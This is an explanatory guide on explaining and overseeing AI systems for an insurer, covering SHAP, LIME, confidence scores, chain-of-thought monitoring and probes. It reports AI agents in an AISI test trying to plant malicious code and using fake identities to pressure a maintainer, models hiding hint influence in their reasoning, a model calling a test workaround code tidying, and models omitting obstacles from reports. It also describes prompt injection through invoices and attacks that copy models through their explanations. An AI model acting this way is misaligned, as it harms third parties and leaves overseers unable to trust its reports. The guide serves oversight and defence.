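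But the record doesn't explain why the invoice scored 87. The price list may have raised the score, or the repair shop may resemble others that committed fraud. ETSI says the rationale for a decision should be clear, but the details it recommends logging explain a decision only in simple systems. If the insurer used a fixed rule, such as flagging every invoice above €5,000 without photos, the trigger would also be the reason. With a trained model, the trigger is only that the score passed 80, and the reasons for the score are somewhere in the model's calculations.

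CEN's draft is less demanding. It defines traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider could do that without knowing why the model gave any particular answer.

The insurer has the invoice and the version number, so it can run model 3.2 again on the same invoice with a corrected price list. If the score falls from 87 to 60, the faulty list was probably why the system flagged the invoice. This test works only if the insurer also kept the old model. Feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs, requires the same records and model.

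For an AI agent, the insurer should also log tool calls, meaning each time the agent uses other software. Suppose the claims assistant prepares a payment of €4,180 for a repair that the assessor estimated at €1,900. A log of the final output would contain only the payment. A log of tool calls would show that the assistant opened the claim, read the assessor's estimate and the shop's invoice, looked up the shop's bank account and prepared the payment without opening the photos.

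This log rules out some explanations. The assistant can't have misread the photos, because it didn't look at them, and it did receive the estimate. But the log doesn't show which of the things it read led to the payment. The assistant may have followed a hidden instruction in the invoice, it may treat every invoice as correct, or somebody may have deleted the sentence about comparing invoices with estimates.

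The insurer can check its log to see whether the prompt was changed, and can search the stored invoice for hidden text. If it finds some, it can run the task in a test environment 20 times with the hidden text and 20 times without, because a language model may act differently each time. If the assistant prepares the full payment 18 times with the text and twice without it, the hidden text is almost certainly the cause. The tools should write this log themselves, because an agent that has followed an attacker's instructions may also misreport what it did.

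## Explaining the individual outputs of predictive models

The insurer's log records that invoice 48213 scored 87, but not the reasons for the score. For models that score or classify structured data (data in fixed fields, such as amounts and dates), ETSI's guide suggests two methods of feature attribution, SHAP and LIME. In its fraud-detection example, reviewers see flagged transactions in order of risk, along with the factors that most influenced each score. Both methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so the insurer can use them even if the vendor keeps the model's inner workings secret.

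### How SHAP divides a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In SHAP, the model's inputs are the team members, and the earnings are the difference between the model's score for a given case, such as an invoice, and a baseline score.

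Suppose a simplified fraud model has only two inputs, the invoice amount and the country of the repair shop's bank account, and gives scores from 0 to 1. SHAP compares the scores for every combination of known inputs:

| Known inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Amount only | 0.30 |
| Country only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of background cases. To score "amount only", it keeps this invoice's amount, inserts the country from each of, say, 40 past invoices, and averages the 40 scores.

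How much the amount adds depends on the order. If it comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30. If it comes after the country, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90. SHAP averages the two:

Amount = ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.45

Country = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.35

Together they make 0.80, which is exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The general formula does the same for any number of inputs:

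φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in a set S, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs are known. The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

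Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output by adding up contributions from its inputs, only one has a particular set of desirable properties. This result is mathematical and doesn't show that the figures help anyone judge an invoice.

The number of combinations doubles with every input, from 4 for two inputs to over a million for 20. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, therefore tries only a sample of the combinations and estimates the rest. In Patel (2026), *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, each estimate for a model with 12 inputs took about 2.5 seconds. At that speed, the insurer could explain a day's 400 invoices in about 17 minutes.

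### What a reviewer can conclude from the figures

A claims handler who sees "amount +0.45, country +0.35" can conclude that the invoice scored well above the baseline and that the amount accounts for somewhat more of the difference than the country does. If the amount were typical, however, the score would fall by about 0.70, not the 0.45 shown, because the score with only the country known is 0.20.

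The two figures differ because the inputs interact. On its own, the amount adds 0.20 and the country adds 0.10. The other 0.50 appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. A model that scored 0.55 with the amount only and 0.45 with the country only would produce the same explanation, even though its inputs don't interact. If the combination matters, the insurer should show the handler all four scores.

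The SHAP figures explain the model's score, including any mistake in it, but they do not show that the invoice is fraudulent. If the model learned to give invoices from small repair shops higher scores, SHAP may reveal that shop size raised the score, but a person has to decide whether it should have. ETSI TS 104 224 mentions this use, noting that explanation methods have uncovered misleading patterns that models learned from their data.

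### How LIME explains a score

LIME is slightly older, and it explains a complicated model by imitating it with a simple one close to the case in question. For an invoice, it works like this:

1. Create several thousand variants of the invoice by changing its inputs.
2. Ask the model to score each variant.
3. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to those scores.
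5. Show the inputs with the largest weights.

The result describes how the score changes for invoices close to this one. For example, another €1,000 would add about 0.08. By default, LIME sorts numbers into four ranges, so the handler might instead see "amount above €3,200" with a weight next to it. Unlike SHAP's contributions, these weights don't have to add up to the difference between the score and a baseline.

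*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME and tested it with people who had no machine-learning expertise. They used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and to greatly improve a poor text classifier by changing its inputs. These results support using LIME to find faults in a model as a whole, but they are weaker evidence that a handler can rely on the explanation for one particular invoice.

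### Why the explanations can mislead

Suppose the insurer switches SHAP's background cases from ordinary invoices to invoices that the model flagged earlier. The baseline rises to 0.60. Flagged invoices tend to be large, so the score with only the country known might rise to 0.80, while the score with only the amount known might be 0.65. The amount now contributes 0.075 and the country 0.225, so the country is now the main reason, although neither the invoice nor the model has changed. Both explanations are correct, but one compares the invoice with ordinary invoices and the other with flagged ones. The insurer should choose one comparison in advance and record it with each explanation.

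**Correlated inputs.** SHAP and LIME create combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a €9,000 repair that took ten minutes. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its scores for them may be meaningless. Aas and colleagues, whose work Patel summarises, showed that Shapley values become inaccurate when software treats related inputs as independent. They proposed filling gaps only with values that fit the known inputs. But an input the model ignores can then be credited because it is related to one the model uses. For example, a refused customer might read that their postcode counted against them when the model never used it.

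Kernel SHAP and LIME use random samples, so running either one twice on the same case can give different figures. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in LIME. Patel later measured the problem on a model that used census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000, and found that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP.

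Patel also replaced each person's exact age with one of three, five or ten representative ages, without retraining the model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people. But depending on the grouping, 45% to 94% kept the same predicted class while SHAP's figure for age changed by more than reruns would normally explain. Some of that change is legitimate, since the model received a different age. The ranking of inputs barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. The test covered only one model and one altered input, but it suggests that a handler's screen should show the main reasons in order, without decimals.

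In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and a simpler method on 32 datasets. They checked whether the inputs named in each explanation influenced the prediction, and whether small changes to a case altered its explanation. They also compared cases that every model got right with cases that every model got wrong. Explanation quality depended mainly on the dataset, so a vendor's good results on another company's data are weak evidence about the insurer's invoices. Quality also didn't always follow the models' accuracy, so an accurate model can still come with poor explanations.

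According to Patel, Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods frequently disagree about the same prediction and that practitioners resolve these disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. An operator that runs both methods and shows whichever explanation looks more sensible will tend to hide the model's mistakes. It is better to choose a method before launch and treat disagreement as a reason to examine the case more closely.

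Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can hide a biased model behind innocent-looking SHAP and LIME explanations. Both methods create artificial combinations of input values. A model can detect these and apply a harmless rule to them, while applying a biased rule to real applicants. Patel also cites Hwang and colleagues, who noted that someone could make a discriminatory model look neutral just by changing how its inputs are grouped. An insurer that buys a credit-scoring system should therefore not accept the vendor's explanations as proof of fairness. It can compare refusal rates between groups, or submit pairs of realistic applications that differ in only one respect.

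### Models that people can read directly

The insurer could avoid most of these problems with a model that needs no separate explanation. A points table could produce the four scores from the SHAP example by giving every invoice 10 points and adding 20 for a high amount, 10 for a foreign bank account and another 50 if both apply. A handler can see at once that the combination adds the most points. The explanation is the calculation itself, so it can't vary between runs or depend on a choice of background cases.

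A model that people are meant to understand by reading it has to stay small, because nobody can follow a table with 400 rows or a decision tree with thousands of branches, even if each row or branch is simple. A readable rule can still be bad, but people can see it and argue about it.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP because the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for structured data with meaningful inputs, the difference in accuracy between complex and simpler models is often small. Patel's experiment offers limited support for this view. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, was 0.914 with exact ages and never fell below 0.909 with grouped ones.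 But grouping ages simplified only one of 12 inputs, and the model still consisted of 200 decision trees.

There is no general figure for how much accuracy a readable model gives up, so the insurer has to train both kinds of model and compare them on the same invoices. Suppose 100 fraudulent invoices arrive each month and both models flag the same number of invoices. The complex model catches 80 of the fraudulent ones and the points table catches 74. If handlers stop 70% of the fraud they see, the complex model prevents about four more fraudulent payments a month. At €2,000 each, that saves €8,400 a month, which may well justify the less readable model. A similar difference in accuracy might not justify it for credit scoring, where refused customers can demand an explanation. In both cases, the points table is a sensible starting point because it provides a baseline for measuring what a complex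 model adds.

### Whether an explanation protects people's rights

In the guide's fraud example, ETSI claims that using SHAP or LIME to help operators understand decisions and intervene "grants individuals the right" not to be subject to solely automated decisions. This is legally wrong, because the right comes from the GDPR and customers have it whether or not the insurer uses SHAP or LIME. A more charitable reading is that explanations help the insurer provide the human decision that customers are entitled to.

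How much an explanation helps oversight depends on what the reviewer does with it. Suppose an employee reviews a refused request to pay in instalments, and the screen shows that missed payments raised the customer's risk score by 0.40. If the employee finds this plausible and confirms the refusal, they know why the model refused but have not considered whether it should have. In a meaningful review, the employee would check that the missed payments are real, read the customer's reply that the bank had frozen their account by mistake, and have the authority to approve the request anyway. The explanation helps by showing which record to check first.

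SHAP doesn't fully answer the customer's question either, because a contribution of 0.40 doesn't show how many fewer missed payments would have changed the result. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested giving this kind of information. The insurer can find it by rerunning the model with one missed payment fewer, then two, until the result changes. The answer is called a counterfactual explanation, and it is easier to understand than a list of contributions but also more useful to an attacker.

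### How explanations help people copy a model

Suppose the insurer lets repair shops check an invoice online before they submit it, and returns a score with an explanation. A dishonest shop could send hundreds of invented invoices and train its own model on the answers, which is called model extraction. With a good copy of the insurer's model, the shop could test fraudulent invoices in private until it found one that would pass.

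Some explanations let an attacker copy a model with far fewer queries. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In an early one, Milli and colleagues copied a model that recognises handwritten digits. They reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries when the service returned gradients, which show how a tiny change to each input would affect the output. They needed 1,000 queries when it returned only the predicted digit.

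SHAP and LIME seem to reveal less about a model. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked five types of model on six datasets with at most 1,000 queries each. An existing attack used SHAP or LIME to decide which inputs to vary. When they chose the inputs at random instead, the copies' rate of agreement with the original model differed by less than one percentage point on average for either method.

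One part of LIME's output did help, namely the boundaries of the ranges into which it sorts numbers. Using them raised agreement by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. But the default boundaries depend only on the data, so the attackers could calculate nearly the same ones from their own data. They built an improved attack that used no explanations. Against one model that recommends crops, the copies agreed with the original this often:

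| Attack | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| Existing attack, service hides LIME's boundaries | 39.5% |
| Existing attack, service shows them | 80.4% |
| Improved attack, no explanations | 91.6% |

An operator that tested only the existing attack would have concluded that hiding the boundaries works. The improved attack assumes that the attackers have some similar data, see the model's probabilities and know what type of model it is. In two of the datasets, when the attackers had data on only about a third of the crops or digits, the service's own boundaries gave them a 5.4-point advantage over boundaries they calculated themselves.

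For structured data, limiting queries probably protects a model more than withholding SHAP or LIME explanations. Under provision 5.2.2-2, Developers that offer outside customers an API (a connection through which other software can use the model) shall apply controls against attacks through it. ETSI gives rate limits on access as an example.

Counterfactual explanations need more caution because each one shows roughly where the model's decision changes. Oksuz and colleagues report that Aïvodji and colleagues used them to build a copy that agreed with the original in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that counterfactuals that make the smallest possible changes to the input can be used to copy decision trees and groups of trees efficiently, in some cases exactly. A customer who receives one counterfactual about a real refusal learns very little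 about the model, but an online form that produces one for any invented applicant could reveal most of it.

### How explanations expose personal data

Explanations can also reveal whose data trained a model. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that gradient-based explanations can leak a significant amount of this information. Oksuz and colleagues report that a later attack on an image model, by Liu and colleagues, identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images while wrongly identifying only 0.1% of other images as training data. Part of that success came from techniques other than the use of explanations. Even these low rates would matter to the people identified if the records concerned fraud investigations.

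Another attack uses an explanation to recover the data of the person it describes, even if that person was never in the training data. In a simple linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average. If each year of age adds 0.01 to a score and the average age is 45, a SHAP value of +0.12 for age means the customer is 57. Recovering inputs is harder with complex models, but *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) reports reconstructing private inputs from explanations on Google, Microsoft and IBM services. If an insurer deletes a customer's details from a report but leaves in the SHAP values, the report may not be anonymous.

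Each defence covers only part of the problem. Differentially private training adds noise to limit how much any one record can influence the model. This helps against membership inference, but it doesn't prevent copying or protect the customer in the last example. Developers can also make the explanations less precise. Oksuz and colleagues report that the methods in *DeepLeak* (2026) cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Those tests used images, so an insurer would have to repeat them on its own data.

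### ETSI's case for openness

ETSI discusses this conflict in Annex B of TS 104 224, which is informative and so contains no requirements. ETSI cites Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cryptosystem should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. It extends this principle to AI, saying that making the purpose of the algorithms, the data and the model public should not harm the system's security.

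The comparison with cryptography is attractive but incomplete, because a fraud model has no obvious equivalent of a key. A cryptographic key is short, random and easy to replace, and a well-designed system doesn't reveal it in use. A fraud model is much harder to replace, and every score it returns reveals a little about which invoices it flags. ETSI concedes that the methods for making a model open while protecting it from theft "are still under study and development".

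The principle is still useful for designing the rest of the process. The insurer should assume that fraudsters will eventually learn how the model works, and keep some protection that doesn't depend on their ignorance. Random checks of unflagged invoices are one such protection, and the random choice is probably the closest thing the insurer has to a key, because even a shop with a perfect copy of the model couldn't predict which invoices handlers will open.

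EN 304 223 leans towards limiting what a model's outputs reveal. Under provision 5.2.5-4, Developers should evaluate outputs to ensure that operators and End-users cannot reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data. In the guide's example for this provision, ETSI suggests that a fraud team replace exact results with risk categories to obscure the decision logic. In the guidance on Principle 4, however, the same team shows reviewers the key factors behind each score.

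ETSI doesn't reconcile the two suggestions. Applying one to outsiders and the other to staff wouldn't resolve the conflict, because claims handlers are also End-users and 5.2.5-4 covers them. Both provisions are recommendations, so a Developer can decide how much its reviewers need to see. A vendor may use 5.2.5-4 to justify giving operators only "high", "medium" or "low", unless the contract requires more.

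### Giving each group the detail it needs

The practical answer is to give people different amounts of detail. Oksuz and colleagues found that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works, and they note that a 2025 review recommends access according to role. For the insurer, that could look like this:

| Who | What they receive | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers | The score, the main reasons in order, any important combination, and the invoice and photos | Access only to assigned cases, with a log of exports |
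| Repair shops | Whether the insurer is holding the invoice, which documents it needs, and how to complain | No scores, and a limit on the number of checks |
| Refused customers | The data used, how it affected the result, and what change would have led to approval | One explanation for each real decision, sent securely |
| Assessors | The model, the background cases, full SHAP figures and test results | Supervised access and a duty of confidentiality |

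The law sets a minimum for the customer row, so the insurer can't cut it down just because an explanation might help an attacker. ETSI considers it reasonable to expect a high-risk system to be fully open to assessors.

The insurer can test these choices before launch, which would also follow provision 5.2.5-4. It could ask a tester to copy the fraud model using only what a repair shop can see, then repeat the attack with the same number of queries plus SHAP explanations. If the copy agrees with the model on 84% of invoices without the explanations and 85% with them, hiding the explanations does little to prevent copying, and the insurer should lower the limit on checks instead.

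## How far the behaviour of large language models can be explained

SHAP can divide a fraud score among a handful of inputs, but the insurer's drafting assistant reads a claims file of several thousand words and writes a letter. A list of what each word contributed would not be useful. ETSI's guide therefore suggests other kinds of explanation for language models. A large platform could return confidence scores and reasoning summaries with its answers. A small company with a legal model could return references to the principles or past cases "that influenced the output". Reviewers of a chatbot that sorts cases could get a summary of its reasoning, such as the key things the user wrote.

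The guide's entry for provision 5.1.4-2 doesn't cover how reliable these are. All three can help a claims handler, but none reliably shows why the model produced its output.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a number, such as 90%, attached to an answer. Software can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. It can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, or run the same question 20 times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can produce different scores for the same answer. Word probabilities also depend on phrasing. If a policyholder has to pay the first €250 of a claim, the model may divide its probability between "your excess is €250" and "you pay the first €250", so each sentence gets a lower probability than the fact they both express.

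A score is calibrated if answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. The insurer can test this by checking 1,000 such answers, but a good overall result can hide a bad one:

| Type of claim | Answers marked 90% | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Boats | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A handler who trusts the score on a boat claim will be wrong more often than right. ETSI's guide refers readers to a paper on this problem, *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso and colleagues), which aims for scores that are accurate within groups as well as overall. The insurer should also repeat the test after each model update. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less well calibrated during the later training that prepared it for use as an assistant.

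Even a well-calibrated confidence score doesn't explain why the model gave an answer. Handlers who are short of time can use it to decide which letters to read first, but it is a poor defence against an attacker. If a repair estimate contains a hidden instruction to recommend payment in full and the model follows it, the score may well be high, because the instruction leaves little doubt about what to write. The insurer shouldn't let high-scoring answers skip review when an outsider supplied the text.

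### References to sources

The value of a reference as evidence depends on how the software produced it, however strong it looks. Some systems search an archive first and have the model write its answer from the documents they find. Others let the model name sources from memory, or search for matching documents after the answer is finished. The reader often can't tell which method a system used.

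References that a language model generates from memory may not exist. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Searching an archive mostly prevents this, since the software can confirm that the cited document is there, but it doesn't guarantee that the document supports the sentence. For example, a draft letter rejecting an insurance claim for a burst pipe might cite clause 14 of the policy, which exists but excludes only floods. The claims handler will notice the error only by reading the clause.

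A reference to a passage doesn't show that the passage "influenced the output", in ETSI's words, because a passage can support an answer without having led to it. To test whether clause 14 influenced a refusal, the insurer can delete it from the file and run the task again several times. If the assistant still refuses the claim, the clause wasn't necessary for the refusal, and the assistant may have relied on something else, such as a hostile note from an earlier handler. This test works even when another company runs the model.

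A handler who only has to decide whether to send the letter may not need that test, because if the clause excludes the claim, the refusal is correct however the model arrived at it.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. ETSI's "reasoning summaries" would normally be summaries of this text. A chain of thought reads like an explanation, but whether it explains the answer depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer.

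*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra text to work out the answer, but use that text in a way the words don't reflect. Or it may carry information in its choice or order of words, which a reader wouldn't notice. Each needs its own test. Researchers can add a cue and see whether the reasoning mentions it, damage the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, or reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether that alone hurts performance.

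In the best-known test with cues, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers counted how often the chain of thought then mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer shouldn't take a long, careful-looking argument as a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

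Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Models that learned through this training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They answered 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint made a big difference:

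| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models were more likely to mention hints that suggested rule-breaking than hints that applied ordinary social pressure. This is a problem for the insurer because a dishonest repair shop is more likely to write "as your office already agreed" than to suggest fraud openly. Exam questions are very different from invoices, so the insurer would have to test its own assistant with such phrases.

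The percentages also depend heavily on how the cases are judged. Young had one AI model judge every case, which gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A second method, which searched for keywords and then passed unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two results were 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is almost twice Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient or the model had changed. A vendor that advertises "90% faithful reasoning" therefore tells the insurer very little unless it also describes the hints and the judge.

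Young's most useful result for operators comes from comparing the models' reasoning with their final answers. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that the multiple-choice questions called only for a letter from A to D, and nobody asked the models what had influenced their choice. Either way, an operator who sees only the final answer misses most of these mentions.

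### Newer models and shorter reasoning

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra was harder to supervise through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A second AI model acted as a monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done, based on only its reasoning, only its actions and final outputs, or everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs, so chains of thought still contain useful evidence. But monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

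Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short, sometimes empty or nearly empty, and tended to omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needed. Longer reasoning closed much of the gap, but not in every test. When researchers added a patient's opinion to one set of health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the opinion. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. In a coding test that no model could pass honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code tidying, while Sol more openly described bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate concealment.

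Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although the new model's reasoning remained legible and informative. They also note that Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and developers' methods differ too much for an operator to rank the models.

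Language models will probably continue to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines how OpenAI's training methods affect monitorability. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect it to decline as models become more intelligent.

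Operators often can't read a model's full chain of thought. Developers may withhold it because competitors could train their own models on it, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman recommend giving the raw text to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the developer, but these would not include an ordinary insurer.

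It usually gets a summary instead, which can lose information a second time. If the reasoning mentions an improper influence in 70 of 100 cases, and the summary keeps four out of five of these mentions, the handler would see 56. A model's report on its own work can also have gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November models were more likely to omit obstacles they knew about when reporting what they had done.

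*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. A chain of thought can be unfaithful, leaving out much of what produced an answer, and still reveal that something is wrong. If the assistant's reasoning contains "the invoice tells me to skip the photo check", the insurer has a strong reason to stop the payment, but it learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious.

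### What a model says and what it does

Another way to get an explanation is to ask the model directly, for example whether it would ever pay an invoice that contradicts the assessor's estimate. A test that went wrong in July 2026 shows why the answer may be unreliable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into a real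 open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that, when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This counts against the charitable explanation that the model took the maintainer for part of the exercise. Yet when researchers asked the model about such an attack in a separate conversation, outside the task, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

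Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Few operators would reproduce these permissive conditions. Davies and Bearman, however, cite an evaluation of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues, who concluded that models' explanations of themselves do help predict their behaviour. Both findings can be true, because explanations may improve predictions on average and still fail in the rare case that matters most for security.

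To find out whether the claims assistant follows its payment rules, the insurer has to give it a realistic task in a test environment, with an inflated invoice and a working payment tool, and observe what it does. Asking the assistant about the rules only shows whether it can state them.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the model directly. A language model contains layers of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number as the model processes text. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers mean, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

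Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used attribution graphs to trace the steps behind individual answers. The researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation, in which most units stand for one recognisable concept, and mapped which units influenced which others on the way to an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated units for Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas units for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

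The same work found a case in which the model's explanation did not match its computation. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths, one for the approximate total and one for the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the result, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Anthropic reported that attribution graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person a few hours. If the insurer spent two hours on each of its 400 daily invoices, it would need 800 hours of work a day and, at the same success rate, would still have no satisfying explanation for about 300 of them. The method is better suited to investigating a single serious incident. Better methods than those of 2025 may soon be available.

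Two findings from autumn 2026 suggest that the work could become easier. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Anthropic had needed a readable approximation because the standard view was that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. If these findings hold for other models, researchers could skip some of the preparation and read neurons directly. They would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combined to produce one refusal letter.

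Probes are less ambitious and closer to everyday use. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether something specific is present. The idea goes back at least to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. To build a probe for hidden instructions, the insurer could:

1. Collect 1,000 invoices with hidden instructions and 1,000 without.
2. Run them through the model and save its internal activity each time.
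3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Test it on new invoices, with instructions in a different style.

The last step matters because a probe learns whatever separates the examples. If all the fake instructions were in English and all the clean invoices in German, the probe might only detect English.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), built a probe to detect deceptive answers. In their tests, it caught 95% to 99% of them when set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, but they still judged it insufficient as a robust defence. For an assistant that takes 4,000 actions a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 40 false alarms a day. Checking them at three minutes each would take two hours, which the insurer could manage. But a probe gives only a score, which shows the handler that the activity resembles earlier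 attacks. The handler still has to find the hidden text in the invoice.

### Provision 5.4.2-3 and who can use it

ETSI EN 304 223 recommends in provision 5.4.2-3 that operators and developers monitor the internal states of their AI systems where this could help address security threats or enable future security analytics. The condition no longer depends on their opinion, as it did in the April 2025 edition, which had "where they feel this could".

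The guide's examples of internal states are hidden layers, feature importance and attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each part of the text. For a fraud model, it suggests watching for a sudden drop in the importance of location, which could mean fraudsters have adapted. For a small company that publishes its own language model, it suggests tracking attention weights to see how biases enter during training. The company that runs a chatbot on someone else's model takes no action, because the other party operates the model and the existing logs are sufficient.

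That last example fits many operators. What the insurer can do depends mostly on where the model runs:

| Method | Model hosted by a provider | Open-weight model on the insurer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input and run the task again | Yes | Yes |
| Calculate confidence from word probabilities | Only if the provider returns them | Yes |
| Read the full chain of thought | Often only a summary | Yes |
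| Run probes on internal activity | Usually not | Yes, with labelled examples and a specialist |
| Draw attribution graphs | Usually not | Possible for a few important cases |

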